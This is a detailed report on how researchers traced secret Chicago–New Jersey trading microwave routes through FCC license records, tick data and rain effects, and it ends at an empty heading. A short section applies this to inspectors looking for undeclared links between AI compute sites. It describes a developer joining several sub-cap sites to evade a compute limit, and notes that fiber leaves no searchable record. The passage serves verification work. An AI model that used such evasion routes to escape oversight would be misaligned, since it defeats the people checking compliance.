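# Mapping Secret High-Frequency Trading Radio Networks from Public License Records, and What It Teaches about Finding Undeclared Links between AI Sites

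## Why trading firms used radio, and why radio leaves a public record

High-frequency trading is automated buying and selling by computers that react to market news in millionths of a second and usually hold what they buy only briefly. *Just how fast?* (MacKenzie, 2019) reported that these firms' trades made up about half of all trading on many of the most important financial markets. From about 2010 on, the firms built private chains of microwave radio towers between the Chicago area and northern New Jersey, because radio could carry prices between them faster than any cable.

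The firms did not advertise these networks, and many filed their paperwork through shell companies whose names hid the firm that owned or used the network. In 2019 MacKenzie, who has interviewed people across the industry, could not find out who had ordered a new network that the contractor Scientel seemed to be building, or even whether it was for a trading firm. But US law required the firms to give the coordinates of their towers to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses non-federal radio use in the United States and publishes the coordinates in an online database. *Information Transmission between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2012) reconstructed fifteen complete routes from those filings.

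Trading firms built their secret networks with radio because nothing else was fast enough, and they accepted that the public license records would reveal the routes.

### Why a few milliseconds matter

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed today. One of them, the E-mini, follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. MacKenzie explains that futures are traded so heavily that their prices often move a fraction of a second before share prices do.

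Suppose the E-mini rises. A fund in New Jersey that tracks the same index is now slightly too cheap, because traders' offers to sell it at the old price are still standing. Whoever learns of the rise first can buy at that price, leaving nothing for slower buyers. The traders who posted the offers also want to learn of it first, so that they can withdraw them before selling too cheaply.

The E-mini's price ticked up about 10,000 times on a typical day between 2010 and 2012, and Laughlin and colleagues could identify 20% of all trading in SPY, the largest fund of this kind, as a direct response to changes in the E-mini price. Each message is little more than "up" or "down". They estimated the useful flow at roughly one bit per second, about what Edison's stock ticker carried. The firms therefore needed very little capacity, but they would pay for low latency. Latency in this report means the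 time a message takes to travel one way between two places.

### Light in air and light in glass

The CME's matching computers are in Aurora, Illinois, west of Chicago. US shares trade in suburban New Jersey, where Nasdaq's computers are in Carteret and the New York Stock Exchange's are in Mahwah. Several exchanges owned by Cboe, the Chicago options exchange, run in Equinix NY4, a data center in Secaucus. *A Bird's Eye View of the World's Fastest Networks* (Bhattacherjee, Aqeel and colleagues, 2020) gives the geodesic distances (the shortest over the Earth's surface) from Aurora as 1,176 km to Carteret, 1,174 km to Mahwah and 1,186 km to Secaucus.

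For Carteret, Laughlin and colleagues have 1,179 km. The 3 km between the two teams' figures come to 10 microseconds, which a trader would care about but which makes no difference to the comparison with cable. Light covers 299,792 km in a second, so:

- through air: 1,179 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 3.93 milliseconds
- through glass, at two thirds of that speed: 3.93 ms × 3/2 ≈ 5.90 milliseconds

Air slows light by about 0.03%, which adds about a microsecond over the whole distance. The two-thirds figure for glass is rounded. With the refractive index of 1.4 that Laughlin and colleagues use in one of their estimates, the time in glass is 5.5 ms. Either way, a signal would take over 1.5 ms longer through a perfectly straight fiber than over a perfectly straight radio path, however much was spent on the cable.

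Fiber routes are also not straight, because cables go around lakes and other places where it is hard to lay them. In April 2010, over the fastest fiber then available, share prices in New Jersey responded between 7.25 and 7.95 ms after a price change in Chicago. At two thirds of the speed of light, a signal crosses 1,450 to 1,590 km of glass in that time. Equipment caused some of the delay, so the detour was probably shorter than those figures imply, but it could have been as much as a few hundred kilometers. Later that year, a new cable that the company Spread Networks laid on a shorter path cut the time to about 6.65 ms, which was still 2.7 ms slower than light through air.

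### A chain of towers

A microwave dish sends a narrow beam in a straight line, so the receiving dish has to be in sight of it. To cover a long distance, a firm rents or builds a string of towers. A repeater on each tower picks up the signal from the previous tower and sends it to the next. A radio link between neighboring towers is called a hop, and an unbroken chain of hops between two data centers is called a route. Short stretches of fiber usually connect the last tower at each end to the data center.

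Microwave links between New York and Chicago already existed long before 2010. AT&T opened one on September 1, 1949, to carry telephone calls and television over 838 miles in 34 hops (about 40 km per hop). But the traders needed radios that passed the signal on quickly. Manufacturers had designed for reliability and volume, and nearly every radio on the market in 2010 added tens or even thousands of microseconds at each hop. Over a 50 km hop, a signal arrives only about 83 microseconds sooner through air than through glass fiber, so a repeater that added more delay than that would cancel the advantage. By 2012 manufacturers were advertising radios that added less than 10 microseconds.

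The towers cannot stand very far apart, because the Earth curves. Halfway along a hop, the ground bulges up toward the straight line between the two dishes. Laughlin and colleagues use standard engineering formulas that, put together, give the tower height needed over flat ground, in meters:

height ≈ 8.7 × √(D/f) + D²/(50 × K) + obstacles

Here D is the length of the hop in kilometers and f is the frequency in gigahertz (billions of cycles per second). The first term is the clearance the beam needs. A radio beam is widest midway between the antennas, and anything that enters this region, called the Fresnel zone, weakens the signal. The second term is the bulge of the Earth between the antennas. K corrects for the atmosphere, which bends the beam slightly downward and so helps it over the horizon. A typical value is 4/3.

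For a 60 km hop at 6 GHz, with 10 m of trees and houses in the way, the clearance is 27 m and the bulge is 54 m, so both towers have to be a little over 90 m tall. Doubling the hop to 120 km quadruples the bulge to 216 m and raises the required tower height to about 265 m. Laughlin and colleagues put the limit at roughly 70 km for towers of up to 100 m, which is slightly generous, since the formula gives 113 m at exactly 70 km. Hills can increase or reduce the limit, and planners can't always rent a suitable tower where they want one. Laughlin and colleagues estimate that, in practice, even a well-planned network needs at least 20 or so hops to get from Chicago to New Jersey.

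A route consists of some twenty or more fixed sites in a rough line across Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania. The owner has to report every one to the FCC, which makes the network much easier for an outsider to find.

### Why radio needs a license

If two firms send beams on the same frequency across the same valley, a dish can pick up both signals, and neither message may get through cleanly. Somebody has to decide who uses which frequency where, and in the United States the federal government does. A section of the U.S. Code, *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), requires a license for anyone transmitting by radio. The license lets its holder use a channel for a limited time but does not grant ownership of it.

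The traders had few channels to choose from. Private microwave networks mostly use channels 30 or 40 MHz wide in two bands, around 6 and 11 GHz. Lower frequencies have too little interference-free spectrum, and rain weakens signals at higher ones. By 2012 the corridor between Chicago and New York had become crowded.

Under the rules of the FCC (2015), anyone who wants a new link must first coordinate the frequency with existing users in the area and with everyone who has already applied. A license limits its owner to one frequency, one place and a maximum power, but it also protects the owner, because everyone who comes later has to plan around the link. Engineers can only do that if they know the link's position, height, direction and power, which is why the coordinates are in the file. A trading firm that had spent millions on a route wanted this protection as much as anyone.

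A license application must give the coordinates of the transmitter and the receiver to within one second of latitude and longitude, which in New Jersey is about 31 m north to south and 24 m east to west. It must also give the ground elevation to within a meter, the heights and models of the antennas, the frequencies, the power, and the direction and length of the path. The only identifying information it requires is the applicant's name and address, which a shell company can provide.

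The timing also helps an outsider, because in the main microwave bands an applicant must file with the FCC before transmitting. An applicant who has finished the coordination and met some other conditions may start transmitting while the application is still pending.

License records can miss links, because some bands require no license. Bhattacherjee and colleagues think firms are unlikely to use those bands between Chicago and New Jersey because the airwaves there are so congested. A license also shows only that a firm is allowed to transmit, not that it does.

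### One license, field by field

A license record is the public entry for a single radio license, and the licensee is the legal entity it names. The example below is for a license held by Webline Holdings, one of the trading networks in the study by Bhattacherjee and colleagues, who found little about the company online. The names and dates come from *Overview for Microwave License WQUV913* and the technical details from *Path 1 of Microwave License WQUV913*, both published by Radyn, a company that republishes FCC data.

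| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call sign | WQUV913 |
| Radio service | Microwave Industrial/Business Pool (code MG) |
| Licensee | Webline Holdings LLC, Norwalk, Connecticut |
| Contact | "Network Services" and a general company mailbox; no person named |
| Granted | October 28, 2014 |
| Expired | October 28, 2024 |
| Cancelled | December 28, 2024 |
| Transmitter | Bridgewater Township, New Jersey; 40°36′41.1″ N, 74°34′11.0″ W |
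| Antenna height | 245.1 ft (75 m) above ground |
| Receiver | 40°41′30.5″ N, 74°55′30.0″ W; call sign WQUV912 |
| Direction | 286.7° (a little north of west) |
| Length of hop | 19.48 miles (31.3 km) |
| Frequency | 6226.89 MHz |
| Data rate | 50 to 174 megabits per second, in five settings |

The coordinates are the most useful part. They put the tower about 27 km west of Nasdaq's computers in Carteret. From the tower, the geodesic to Aurora has a bearing of about 281°, and the beam points at 286.7°, within six degrees of it. A utility or a county police force could also own a link like this, so one hop is weak evidence of a trading network. Twenty hops in a row, all pointing the same way and ending near an exchange, would be hard to explain as anything else.

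Some of the fields can also be checked against each other. The two pairs of coordinates determine the hop's direction and length, and the calculated values match the filed ones. A mistyped digit would cause a mismatch unless the error was very small.

The license also lists the receiver's call sign, WQUV912, which identifies the license for the next tower. A reader can repeat the process there and follow the links west from license to license. WQUV913 has four paths. One leads to WQUV912, one to a second tower, and two to a single site, one near 11 GHz and the other near 19 GHz.

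This license lapsed after ten years, but the lapse doesn't show that the network ended. Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQUV994* lists another Webline license, granted on September 7, 2024, as active until October 29, 2034. That grant is almost certainly a renewal, because the call sign is from the same series as WQUV913 and the expiry date is ten years and a day after WQUV913's. Treating the grant date as the date Webline put up the link would therefore place it about a decade too late.

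The names are much less informative. The record lists a company, an office in Connecticut and a mailbox, but not who pays for the network or what is sent over it.

### Searching the database

These records are in the FCC's Universal Licensing System, which anyone can search by call sign, licensee or type of radio service (FCC, 2016). Sulhoff, an FCC analyst, notes in *Access to Licensed Spectrum for Broadband* that users can also search by coordinates, county or frequency band, or download the whole database. Someone who knows only where an exchange keeps its computers can therefore find the licenses around the building and then look up every other license those licensees hold. Radyn's *Microwave License Search* searches up to 250 miles around any point and exports the results to Google Earth.

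The system is still running. In a March 2026 notice, *Information Collection Being Reviewed by the Federal Communications Commission*, the FCC describes online public access to licensing information as one of the system's purposes.

### The same question about AI sites

Inspectors checking an agreement on AI could face a similar search. Suppose governments agree to cap the computing power of any single site. A developer could then build several sites, each below the cap, and join them with data links fast enough for them to work as one. Inspectors who only counted the chips at each site would find nothing wrong. They would also need to know which links exist between the sites, especially undeclared links, meaning data connections that the agreement requires a party to report but that the party has not reported.

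Searching license records would not normally reveal links between AI sites, because those sites would normally connect over fiber. Outsiders with no special access found the trading firms' secret links from their desks by using the coordinates in public radio licenses. Fiber has no equivalent file to search, since light inside a strand of glass does not interfere with anyone else's signal and so needs no spectrum license.

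## The 2012 reconstruction of fifteen routes between Chicago and New Jersey

One hop pointing toward Aurora is weak evidence of a trading route, so an outsider has to assemble the whole chain. Laughlin and colleagues, who work in astronomy, physics and law, wrote software that read the FCC's licensing database and reconstructed the routes tower by tower. They found fifteen complete routes whose licenses the FCC had granted, or the owners had applied for, by September 1, 2012.

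### Joining hops into routes

In the two years before that date, the FCC received 187,338 applications for microwave licenses at fixed sites, covering about 93,600 paths across the country. Applicants revise and update their filings, so even a short chain produces many files. Jefferson Microwave, whose route had only 20 hops, accounted for 91.

Laughlin and colleagues say little about how their software worked, but the job is fairly mechanical, because each license names the neighboring towers. SW Networks, one of the fifteen licensees, even numbered its sites in order:

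- Site 8 has links to sites 7 and 9 (Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOI733*).
- Site 10 has links to sites 9 and 11 (Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOI735*).
- Site 11 has links to sites 10 and 12 (Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOI736*).

Those three records are enough to trace an unbroken chain of five hops. The FCC granted all three licenses on October 11, 2011.

For routes that split into parallel branches or ended at several data centers, Laughlin and colleagues used the shortest path where they could. They measured each route from its first tower to its last, leaving out the fiber at the ends. They also left out the cabling between the radios on each tower, which they estimated at about 150 m per tower, adding 0.75 microseconds at each tower and 15 to 60 microseconds over a whole route.

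### The formula for excess latency

Excess latency is the delay a route adds to the time light needs along the geodesic. Laughlin and colleagues split it into a part that comes from the radios and a part that comes from the detour:

excess latency = N × L + D/c

N is the number of hops, L is the delay at each radio, D is the extra distance compared with the geodesic, and c is the speed of light.

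A license record contains everything in the formula except the radio delay, L. Applicants have to name the radio model, but manufacturers generally kept each model's delay confidential. Most of the delay comes from buffering. A digital radio collects a block of data before sending it on, either to add an error-correcting code or to complete a packet. Storing a 64-byte block and reading it out again at 100 megabits per second takes 10.24 microseconds. Laughlin and colleagues assumed a round 10 microseconds for every radio on every route.

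For Jefferson Microwave, with 20 hops and about 9 km of extra distance:

- radios: 20 × 10 = 200 microseconds
- detour: 9 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 30 microseconds
- excess latency: 230 microseconds

For SW Networks, with 77 hops and 150 km of extra distance:

- radios: 77 × 10 = 770 microseconds
- detour: 150 km ÷ 299,792 km/s ≈ 500 microseconds
- excess latency: 1,270 microseconds

Adding the time along the geodesic gives about 4.19 ms for Jefferson and 5.24 ms for SW Networks. Both would be faster than Spread Networks' cable, which takes 6.65 ms, but a trader on the SW Networks route would receive every price change about a millisecond after a trader on Jefferson's.

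The assumed delay of 10 microseconds per hop matters when two routes have similar latencies. Zen Networks also had 9 km of extra distance but needed 31 hops, so its estimated excess latency is 340 microseconds. If Zen had bought radios with a delay of 6 microseconds while Jefferson's took 10, Zen would have been slightly faster (216 microseconds against 230). Faster radios could not have closed the gap for SW Networks, because its detour alone added 500 microseconds.

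### Where the extra distance comes from

A route can deviate far from the geodesic without getting much longer if it does so gradually. Laughlin and colleagues calculate that a 1,200 km route could pass about 70 km north or south of the geodesic and still add less than 10 km. Sharp turns between neighboring hops add much more. For two equal hops, a turn of θ radians increases the distance by a fraction of about θ²/8, so a 10° turn adds 0.4% and a 20° turn adds 1.5%.

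SW Networks made a far sharper turn than that in northern Indiana. The coordinates in Radyn's *Path 1 of Microwave License WQOI735* put site 10 northeast of site 9, 18.7 km away. The next beam runs 25.7 km east-southeast from site 10, according to Radyn's *Path 2 of Microwave License WQOI735*, so the route turns by about 65° there. The two hops total 44.4 km, while the direct distance from site 9 to site 11 is 37.7 km, calculated using the position of site 11 in Radyn's *Path 2 of Microwave License WQOI736*. The turn therefore added 6.7 km, nearly as much as Jefferson's detours added over its entire route to New Jersey.

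A direct hop from site 9 to site 11 would also have saved a radio. On flat ground it would have needed antennas a little over 50 m up, and SW Networks had already mounted dishes at 46 m at site 9 and 64 m at site 10. There may have been a good reason for the corner, such as a hill, a full tower or a frequency someone else was using, but the license doesn't include one.

At Jefferson's tower in Shenandoah, Pennsylvania, by comparison, one dish points west at 282.3° (Radyn's *Path 1 of Microwave License WQPX790*) and another points east at 101.0° (Radyn's *Path 4 of Microwave License WQPX790*), so the route bends by only 1.3°. A bend that small adds just a few meters. These records are from after 2012, and the layout may have changed since then.

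Laughlin and colleagues suspected that most planners had picked their towers one at a time. Suppose a planner at each tower chooses whichever reachable neighbor lies closest to the right direction. With n neighbors to choose from, the planner will typically be off by an angle of around π/n, and the errors add up to:

extra distance ≈ ¼ × (π/n)² × total distance

On a 1,200 km route, that gives about 30 km for ten neighbors and 118 km for five. Nine of the fifteen routes fall between those values, and the density of towers in the FCC's data also fits a range of five to ten neighbors.

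Planning the whole route at once gives much better results. Laughlin and colleagues had a computer plan 7,700 example routes over existing towers, allowing for the chance that a given tower would have no room. It routinely found routes of 19 to 24 hops with only 4 to 10 km of extra distance. Of the real networks, only Jefferson and Zen were in that range. Laughlin and colleagues expected better routes and better radios to bring the best networks to about 4.03 ms, a tenth of a millisecond above the limit set by the speed of light.

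### The fifteen licensees

The table lists the routes that Laughlin and colleagues found, in order of first application. Excess latency includes an assumed 10 microseconds per radio. The data rate is the highest that the licenses allow across all channels combined.

| Licensee | First application | Hops | Extra distance (km) | Excess latency (microseconds) | Data rate (Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
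| AB Services | Sept 22, 2010 | 18 | 129 | 610 | 310 |
| Auburn Data Systems | Dec 11, 2010 | 40 | 38 | 527 | 164 |
| Thought Transmissions | Dec 23, 2010 | 81 | 122 | 1,216 | 135 |
| Appalachian Broadcasting | June 28, 2011 | 26 | 83 | 539 | 382 |
| SW Networks | Aug 2, 2011 | 77 | 150 | 1,270 | 139 |
| Jefferson Microwave | Aug 17, 2011 | 20 | 9 | 230 | 330 |
| Webline Holdings | Sept 29, 2011 | 32 | 14 | 367 | 191 |
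| Newgig Networks | Oct 5, 2011 | 37 | 75 | 620 | 278 |
| World Class Wireless | Oct 7, 2011 | 30 | 60 | 500 | 167 |
| Coralinks | Nov 15, 2011 | 33 | 56 | 518 | 139 |
| Zen Networks | Nov 22, 2011 | 31 | 9 | 340 | 382 |
| High Voltage Communications | Feb 28, 2012 | 25 | 53 | 427 | 334 |
| TRF Services | March 7, 2012 | 31 | 76 | 563 | 167 |
| MVC Research | March 23, 2012 | 36 | 59 | 557 | 167 |
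| Velox Networks | March 30, 2012 | 37 | 92 | 677 | 139 |

AB Services filed first, about a month after Spread Networks opened its cable. Five more licensees started filing between August 2 and October 7, 2011. None of the first five to file was among the six fastest. AB Services had the fewest hops, averaging 70 km each, but its long detour made it only the eleventh fastest. An early filing doesn't prove that service started early. Laughlin and colleagues thought that a builder in a hurry would need 6 to 12 months from the start of licensing, and that several of the routes were almost certainly still under construction.

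The fifteen routes together could carry about 3.4 gigabits per second. A fiber route carries terabits per second, hundreds of times more.

The published table has some small errors. Jefferson and Zen are out of date order, and the two components of Appalachian Broadcasting's latency are swapped and add up to 537, not 539. These errors don't affect the ranking.

A larger problem is that the routes do not all start and end in the same places, so Laughlin and colleagues warn against comparing their total latencies directly. Appalachian Broadcasting's endpoints were 1,128 km apart, about 50 km less than the distance from Aurora to Carteret. That would be consistent with a western end in downtown Chicago, where the CME let customers keep their computers until January 2012. If so, messages from Aurora would have spent roughly another 250 microseconds in fiber that the table does not include.

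### What the networks cost

The number of hops also gave Laughlin and colleagues a way to estimate costs. They put the price of planning, licensing and installing one hop at $100,000 to $250,000, and expected trading networks to pay close to the upper figure for their customized equipment. The fifteen routes have 554 hops between them:

- construction: 554 × $250,000 ≈ $139 million
- tower rent: 554 hops × 16 feet of antenna × $100 per foot per month × 12 months ≈ $10.6 million a year
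- power, maintenance and other running costs: about as much again

Over five years that comes to roughly $250 million. Spread Networks' cable cost about $300 million, according to press estimates, bringing the total for both technologies to over $500 million.

At an estimated $250,000 per hop, the networks' costs ranged from $4.5 million for AB Services to about $20 million for Thought Transmissions. Using fewer radios reduced both delay and cost, so the faster networks were generally cheaper to build. Each estimate is a rule-of-thumb price multiplied by the number of hops, and the hop count is much more reliable than the price.

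### Why the filings stood out

Laughlin and colleagues mapped every path that anyone in the United States had applied for in those two years, and the map clearly showed a triangle between Chicago, New York and Washington. They attributed at least 1,422 paths, totaling 51,606 km, to financial networks between Chicago and New Jersey. (A link counts more than once if it runs in both directions or on several frequencies.) These paths made up 4% of the national total of about 1.3 million km, a share they round to "of order 1/20th".

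By number of paths, the corridor's share was 1.5%. The two shares differ because the traders' hops averaged 36 km, compared with 14 km for all paths in the country. A utility or county government mostly needs to connect sites within its own territory, whereas a trading firm makes each hop as long as the towers allow so that it can cross four states with as few radios as possible. Many other users also have long hops, but few need an unbroken chain of over 1,100 km that ends near an exchange.

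The dishes were on about 490 of the roughly 19,000 towers in the corridor between Chicago and New Jersey. Fifteen chains with 554 hops in total would need 569 towers if they shared none, so several networks must have shared towers. An analyst who found one trading network could therefore look for others among the other licenses on its towers.

### The version published in 2014

Laughlin and colleagues published the study in the *Financial Review* in April 2014. The list of routes was the same as in the working papers of November 2012 and February 2013, and still described the situation on September 1, 2012. The presentation had changed, though. In their manuscript of January 2014, Laughlin and colleagues moved the license analysis into an appendix and dropped the general formula for excess latency. Instead, they worked through the Jefferson route alone, with 7 microseconds per radio:

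- light along the geodesic: 3.96 ms
- detour: 0.03 ms
- radios: 20 × 7 microseconds = 0.14 ms
- total: 4.13 ms

With the 10 microseconds used in the table, the total would be 4.19 ms. Neither figure is a measurement.

The manuscript is also newly inconsistent about the distance between the CME's and Nasdaq's computers. It gives 1,187 km in one place, which is the length of the geodesic between Jefferson's endpoints, but a figure caption still gives the earlier 1,179 km. Only the shorter distance fits the 3.93 ms that Laughlin and colleagues give as the minimum travel time for light.

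The published abstract also omits the earlier total of over $500 million, although the manuscript keeps the estimates behind it. In another change, Laughlin and colleagues linked Jefferson Microwave to a firm called McKay Brothers. At least one of Jefferson's licenses supports this link, because the contact email in Radyn's *Overview for Microwave License WQOV564* is a McKay Brothers address.

### Routes the search missed

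Thought Transmissions held only some of the licenses for its route. Fundamental Broadcasting and Comprehensive Wireless held the rest. Someone who searched for only one of the three names would presumably have found a route with gaps and might have dismissed it. The tower coordinates connect regardless of who holds each license, so a search for this kind of network has to join hops by location.

Laughlin and colleagues also found networks they could not count as complete. China Cat Productions, Pitt Power and Converge Towers had licensed only part of a route, and several others were at an earlier stage. There were also networks from Chicago to Washington and from Washington to New Jersey, which are not among the fifteen.

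Laughlin and colleagues estimated that about 20 organizations were building or running microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey. They based this number on license data, the notices that builders send to other spectrum users before applying, and information from people in the industry. If so, the fifteen complete routes would be about three quarters of the total.

These figures do not establish a 75% detection rate. At least three of the missing networks were already in the database, but their builders had not finished the paperwork. The estimate of 20 also comes partly from the same filings, so a network would be missing from both numbers if its builder had filed nothing and nobody in the industry had heard of it. Laughlin and colleagues allow for networks that "may not show up in the FCC database".

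### What a license cannot reveal

A license is only permission to transmit, so even a complete set of licenses couldn't show whether the network worked, which a competitor would badly want to know. Laughlin and colleagues therefore also timed the reaction of New Jersey share prices to trades in Chicago.

The licenses also don't show how many firms used each route. An owner could keep a route for its own trading or sell capacity to a dozen other firms, and the license would be the same. The fifteen routes could therefore have served fewer than fifteen trading firms, if some paid for several routes, or many more.

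## Checking the licenses against trades and rain

A license doesn't show that a link works, so two groups of researchers looked for other evidence that the networks were carrying prices. Laughlin and colleagues used the reaction times of traders in New Jersey. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020), in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*, tested whether those reactions slowed when it rained along the route from Chicago.

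### Timing the reaction in New Jersey

Exchanges keep tick data, which are time-stamped records of every order and trade. Laughlin and colleagues obtained tick data for 558 trading days, from April 27, 2010 to August 17, 2012. The data included E-mini trades from the CME, orders from Nasdaq, and trades in the SPY fund from all the US exchanges. The Nasdaq files alone came to about 20 terabytes.

For each day they built a response curve:

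1. Go through the trading day one millisecond at a time and pick out each millisecond that ended with the E-mini at a higher price than before.
2. Look at Nasdaq's orders for SPY in each of the 30 milliseconds before that moment and the 30 after it. Count the shares that traders added to the standing offers to buy, plus the shares that disappeared from the standing offers to sell, at the last traded price and one cent either side of it.
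3. Do the same whenever the E-mini falls, but reverse the sign.
4. Add up the counts separately for each delay, and divide by the number of E-mini price changes.

If traders in New Jersey ignored Chicago, the pluses and minuses would roughly cancel and the curve would be flat. On February 15, 2012, a day of typical trading volume, the curve was at about 800 shares in the seventh millisecond after a price change. After a rise in the E-mini, for example, that could mean 400 fewer shares offered for sale and 400 more sought by buyers.

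Laughlin and colleagues built a second curve from changes in SPY's traded price. It is noisier because most orders never lead to a trade.

The CME stamped its records only to the millisecond, which blurs both curves slightly. For example, a message that takes 4.85 ms appears to take 4 ms if it leaves Chicago in the first 0.15 ms of a millisecond, and 5 ms otherwise. So 15% of such messages appear with a delay of 4 ms and 85% with 5 ms.

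### Three milliseconds faster

In the spring of 2010, the first reactions came 7 to 8 ms after a price change in Chicago. By August 2012, this delay had fallen to 3 to 4 ms. The first 1 to 1.5 ms of the drop coincided with the opening of Spread Networks' cable. The remaining drop of about 2 ms was gradual and started around March 2011, six months after AB Services applied for the first license on its route.

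Six months is the short end of the 6 to 12 months that Laughlin and colleagues allowed for building a route in a hurry. On the same assumption, several more routes would have started up in the second half of 2011, and as many as six would have been working by the summer of 2012. One would expect a gradual decline if firms switched over one at a time. In February 2012 the trade curve still peaked at about 7.2 ms, so most trading was probably still following news that came by fiber.

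Some of the improvement came from moving computers rather than from the towers. On January 29, 2012, the CME moved its customers' computers from downtown Chicago to Aurora, where its own were. Before that, a price had to travel from Aurora to a customer's computer downtown, then back again if the customer's radio route began in Aurora. The move could have saved those customers up to half a millisecond. Reaction times dropped again in early July 2012. Laughlin and colleagues suspected that a network with several users had just opened, but they had no direct evidence.

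The 3 ms fall also doesn't apply to every kind of reaction. Trades sped up throughout, and so did the earliest changes in orders, but the time by which half of the order response had happened got later.

Even so, light needs about 5.5 ms to cover the distance in a perfectly straight glass fiber. If the early movements in 2012 were reactions to news from Chicago, some of that news must have come by radio.

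### Reactions that beat light

Some of the movements came too early to be reactions. Light needs 3.93 ms for the trip, but from about the beginning of 2012, SPY's price was moving in the same direction as the E-mini's less than 4 ms after the E-mini moved. The effect grew over the following months.

One explanation is that traders had learned to predict the E-mini. Laughlin and colleagues found that orders at the CME tend to shift by about ten contracts in the 10 ms before the price changes. Suppose a trader's computer in Chicago detects this shift 3 ms before the price change and sends a message over an ordinary fiber cable, which takes 6.65 ms. The message reaches New Jersey 3.65 ms after the price change, so it appears to have traveled faster than light.

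A firm could also set its computers in both places to trade at the same clock time, without sending anything between them. Laughlin and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effects of either method from those of faster links. They concluded that the links had become faster and that prediction or coordination had also increased.

The exchanges vouched for their GPS time stamps, but Laughlin and colleagues had no direct way to check the clocks. They found a good indirect test in the Federal Reserve policy decision released at 2 p.m. on September 18, 2013, which they say some trading firms already knew. Almost $5 million of SPY changed hands in Carteret with a single time stamp, 0.39 ms after 2 p.m., and the CME stamped a burst of E-mini trades at 1 ms after 2 p.m. The bursts would not have lined up so well if either clock had been wrong by much more than a millisecond.

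That is reassuring about the clocks in September 2013, but the study's data end thirteen months earlier. When Laughlin and colleagues could identify a trade in both the Nasdaq and the combined records, its two timestamps differed by up to 2 ms. The parties to a CME trade may also have learned of it before the exchange published it, which would have given them a head start without a faster link.

### The same lag without prices

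Dobrev and Schaumburg (2023), in *High-Frequency Cross-Market Trading*, measured the delay from time stamps alone. For each market, they marked every millisecond with at least one trade. Then they shifted one market's record relative to the other's and counted the matching marks at each offset. Two busy markets often trade in the same millisecond by chance, so they subtracted the average count for offsets of 500 to 1,000 ms, which are far too long to come from a fast link.

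In 2014 the count for the E-mini and SPY was highest where SPY traded 5 ms after the E-mini. Given the rounding, this implies a typical delay of roughly 4.5 to 5.5 ms, including the computers' reaction time. Spread Networks' cable took 6.55 ms even after an upgrade. The most common delay fell steadily from 2010 and leveled off in 2013.

Dobrev and Schaumburg place this peak close to the limit set by the speed of light, which they give as about 4.7 ms to Secaucus. That figure is too high, since light covers the 1,186 km in 3.96 ms. The peak was therefore about a millisecond above the limit, but still much too early for the signal to have traveled by fiber.

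Regulators have an advantage here because they can see who placed each order. In a 2015 report on the market for US government debt, which Dobrev and Schaumburg cite, staff of several agencies applied the same measure to ten leading banks and dealers and to ten leading firms that trade for themselves at high speed. Only the high-speed firms showed the pattern found in the whole market. Even with the names, the regulators had matched trades only to a kind of firm, not to a chain of towers.

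### Rain on the towers

A trader who gets better at predicting prices can look like a trader with a faster link. Weather helps distinguish the two, because rain in Ohio would not delay a trader's predictions by two milliseconds, but heavy rain and snow interrupt microwave links. Users of those links then have to stop trading or fall back on fiber, which their systems do automatically. If firms were using the licensed routes, markets in New Jersey should have reacted more slowly in bad weather.

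Shkilko and Sokolov found that in 2011 and 2012, shares reacted to news from the futures market 2 ms later when it rained or snowed. Their slides for a Bank of Canada workshop, *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2017), give one-way times of 4.5 ms for microwave and 6.5 ms for Spread Networks' cable. The slowdown matches the difference between these times, and it is hard to think of another reason for a delay of that size.

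A working paper from November 2016, *Every cloud has a silver lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2016), uses tower locations from the FCC's records and data from 83 government weather stations along the corridor, which log rain and snow every 15 minutes. It adds up the readings from all the stations because a storm over a single hop can cut the whole chain. An interval counts as heavy precipitation if the total is more than one standard deviation above the mean. About 10.5% of intervals qualified, and a wet spell lasted 49 minutes on average.

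They then looked at trading in the 100 most active exchange-traded funds, allowing for changes in overall market volatility. One of their main measures was price impact, or how far the price moves in the 15 seconds after a trade in favor of the trader who accepted a standing offer. When price impact is high, the people who post offers lose money to someone who knows more than they do.

In heavy rain, price impact fell by 7%, or about 0.04 cents a share, and the cost of trading fell by about as much. The 2020 version gives declines of up to 6.7% in losses to better-informed traders and up to 5.2% in trading costs. The firms with radios had been trading against outdated offers, and in the rain they lost their speed advantage.

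The effect is small, so it matters a good deal whether it turns up only where it should. Shkilko and Sokolov repeated the analysis for storms in other places:

| Where and when it rained heavily | Change in price impact (standard deviations) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago–New Jersey corridor, 2011–2012 | −0.047 | 0.013 |
| Ohio only, with almost no rain at either end of the corridor | −0.060 | 0.013 |
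| Wider area around the corridor | −0.034 | 0.013 |
| Colorado, Utah and Wyoming | +0.006 | 0.016 |
| Chicago–New Jersey corridor, 2013–2014 | +0.007 | 0.013 |

They ran the Ohio test because gloomy weather might slow down the traders themselves, and few financial firms are in Ohio. Rain there had at least as large an effect as rain across the whole corridor. Rain in the Rocky Mountain states made no measurable difference.

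They also checked the futures market in Chicago and found no significant effect of rain there. That would make sense if firms used their limited radio capacity mainly to send prices east, but the estimate (−0.039, with a standard error of 0.044) is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one in New Jersey.

The rain results make the license records much more credible. Licenses for unused towers could look consistent on paper, but a storm in Ohio would not then make New Jersey markets react more slowly. A paper record becomes much stronger evidence when someone can use it to correctly predict the effect of a disturbance that the record's owner doesn't control.

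The rain test confirms that firms were using radio along the corridor, but it doesn't confirm the position of any particular tower. A straight line between Aurora and New Jersey would have given much the same corridor, and moving one tower by 20 km would hardly have changed the results.

### Why the effect disappeared in 2013

The last row of the table reflects wider access to radio, not radios that had stopped working. In early 2013 McKay Brothers, the firm behind Jefferson Microwave, began selling prices sent by radio to any subscriber through a service called Quincy Data. Rain presumably still interrupted the links, but a storm now slowed many competing traders at once, so no small group lost a head start.

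A study that began in 2013 and looked only at trading costs would have found no sign of radio use, even though more firms than before were getting their prices by radio. The cost measure detects unequal access to a link, whereas rain should increase the delay however many firms share the link. Shkilko and Sokolov's case for radio use therefore depends mostly on the 2 ms slowdown, a result from a test they added after the 2016 working paper.

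### Which network carried the orders?

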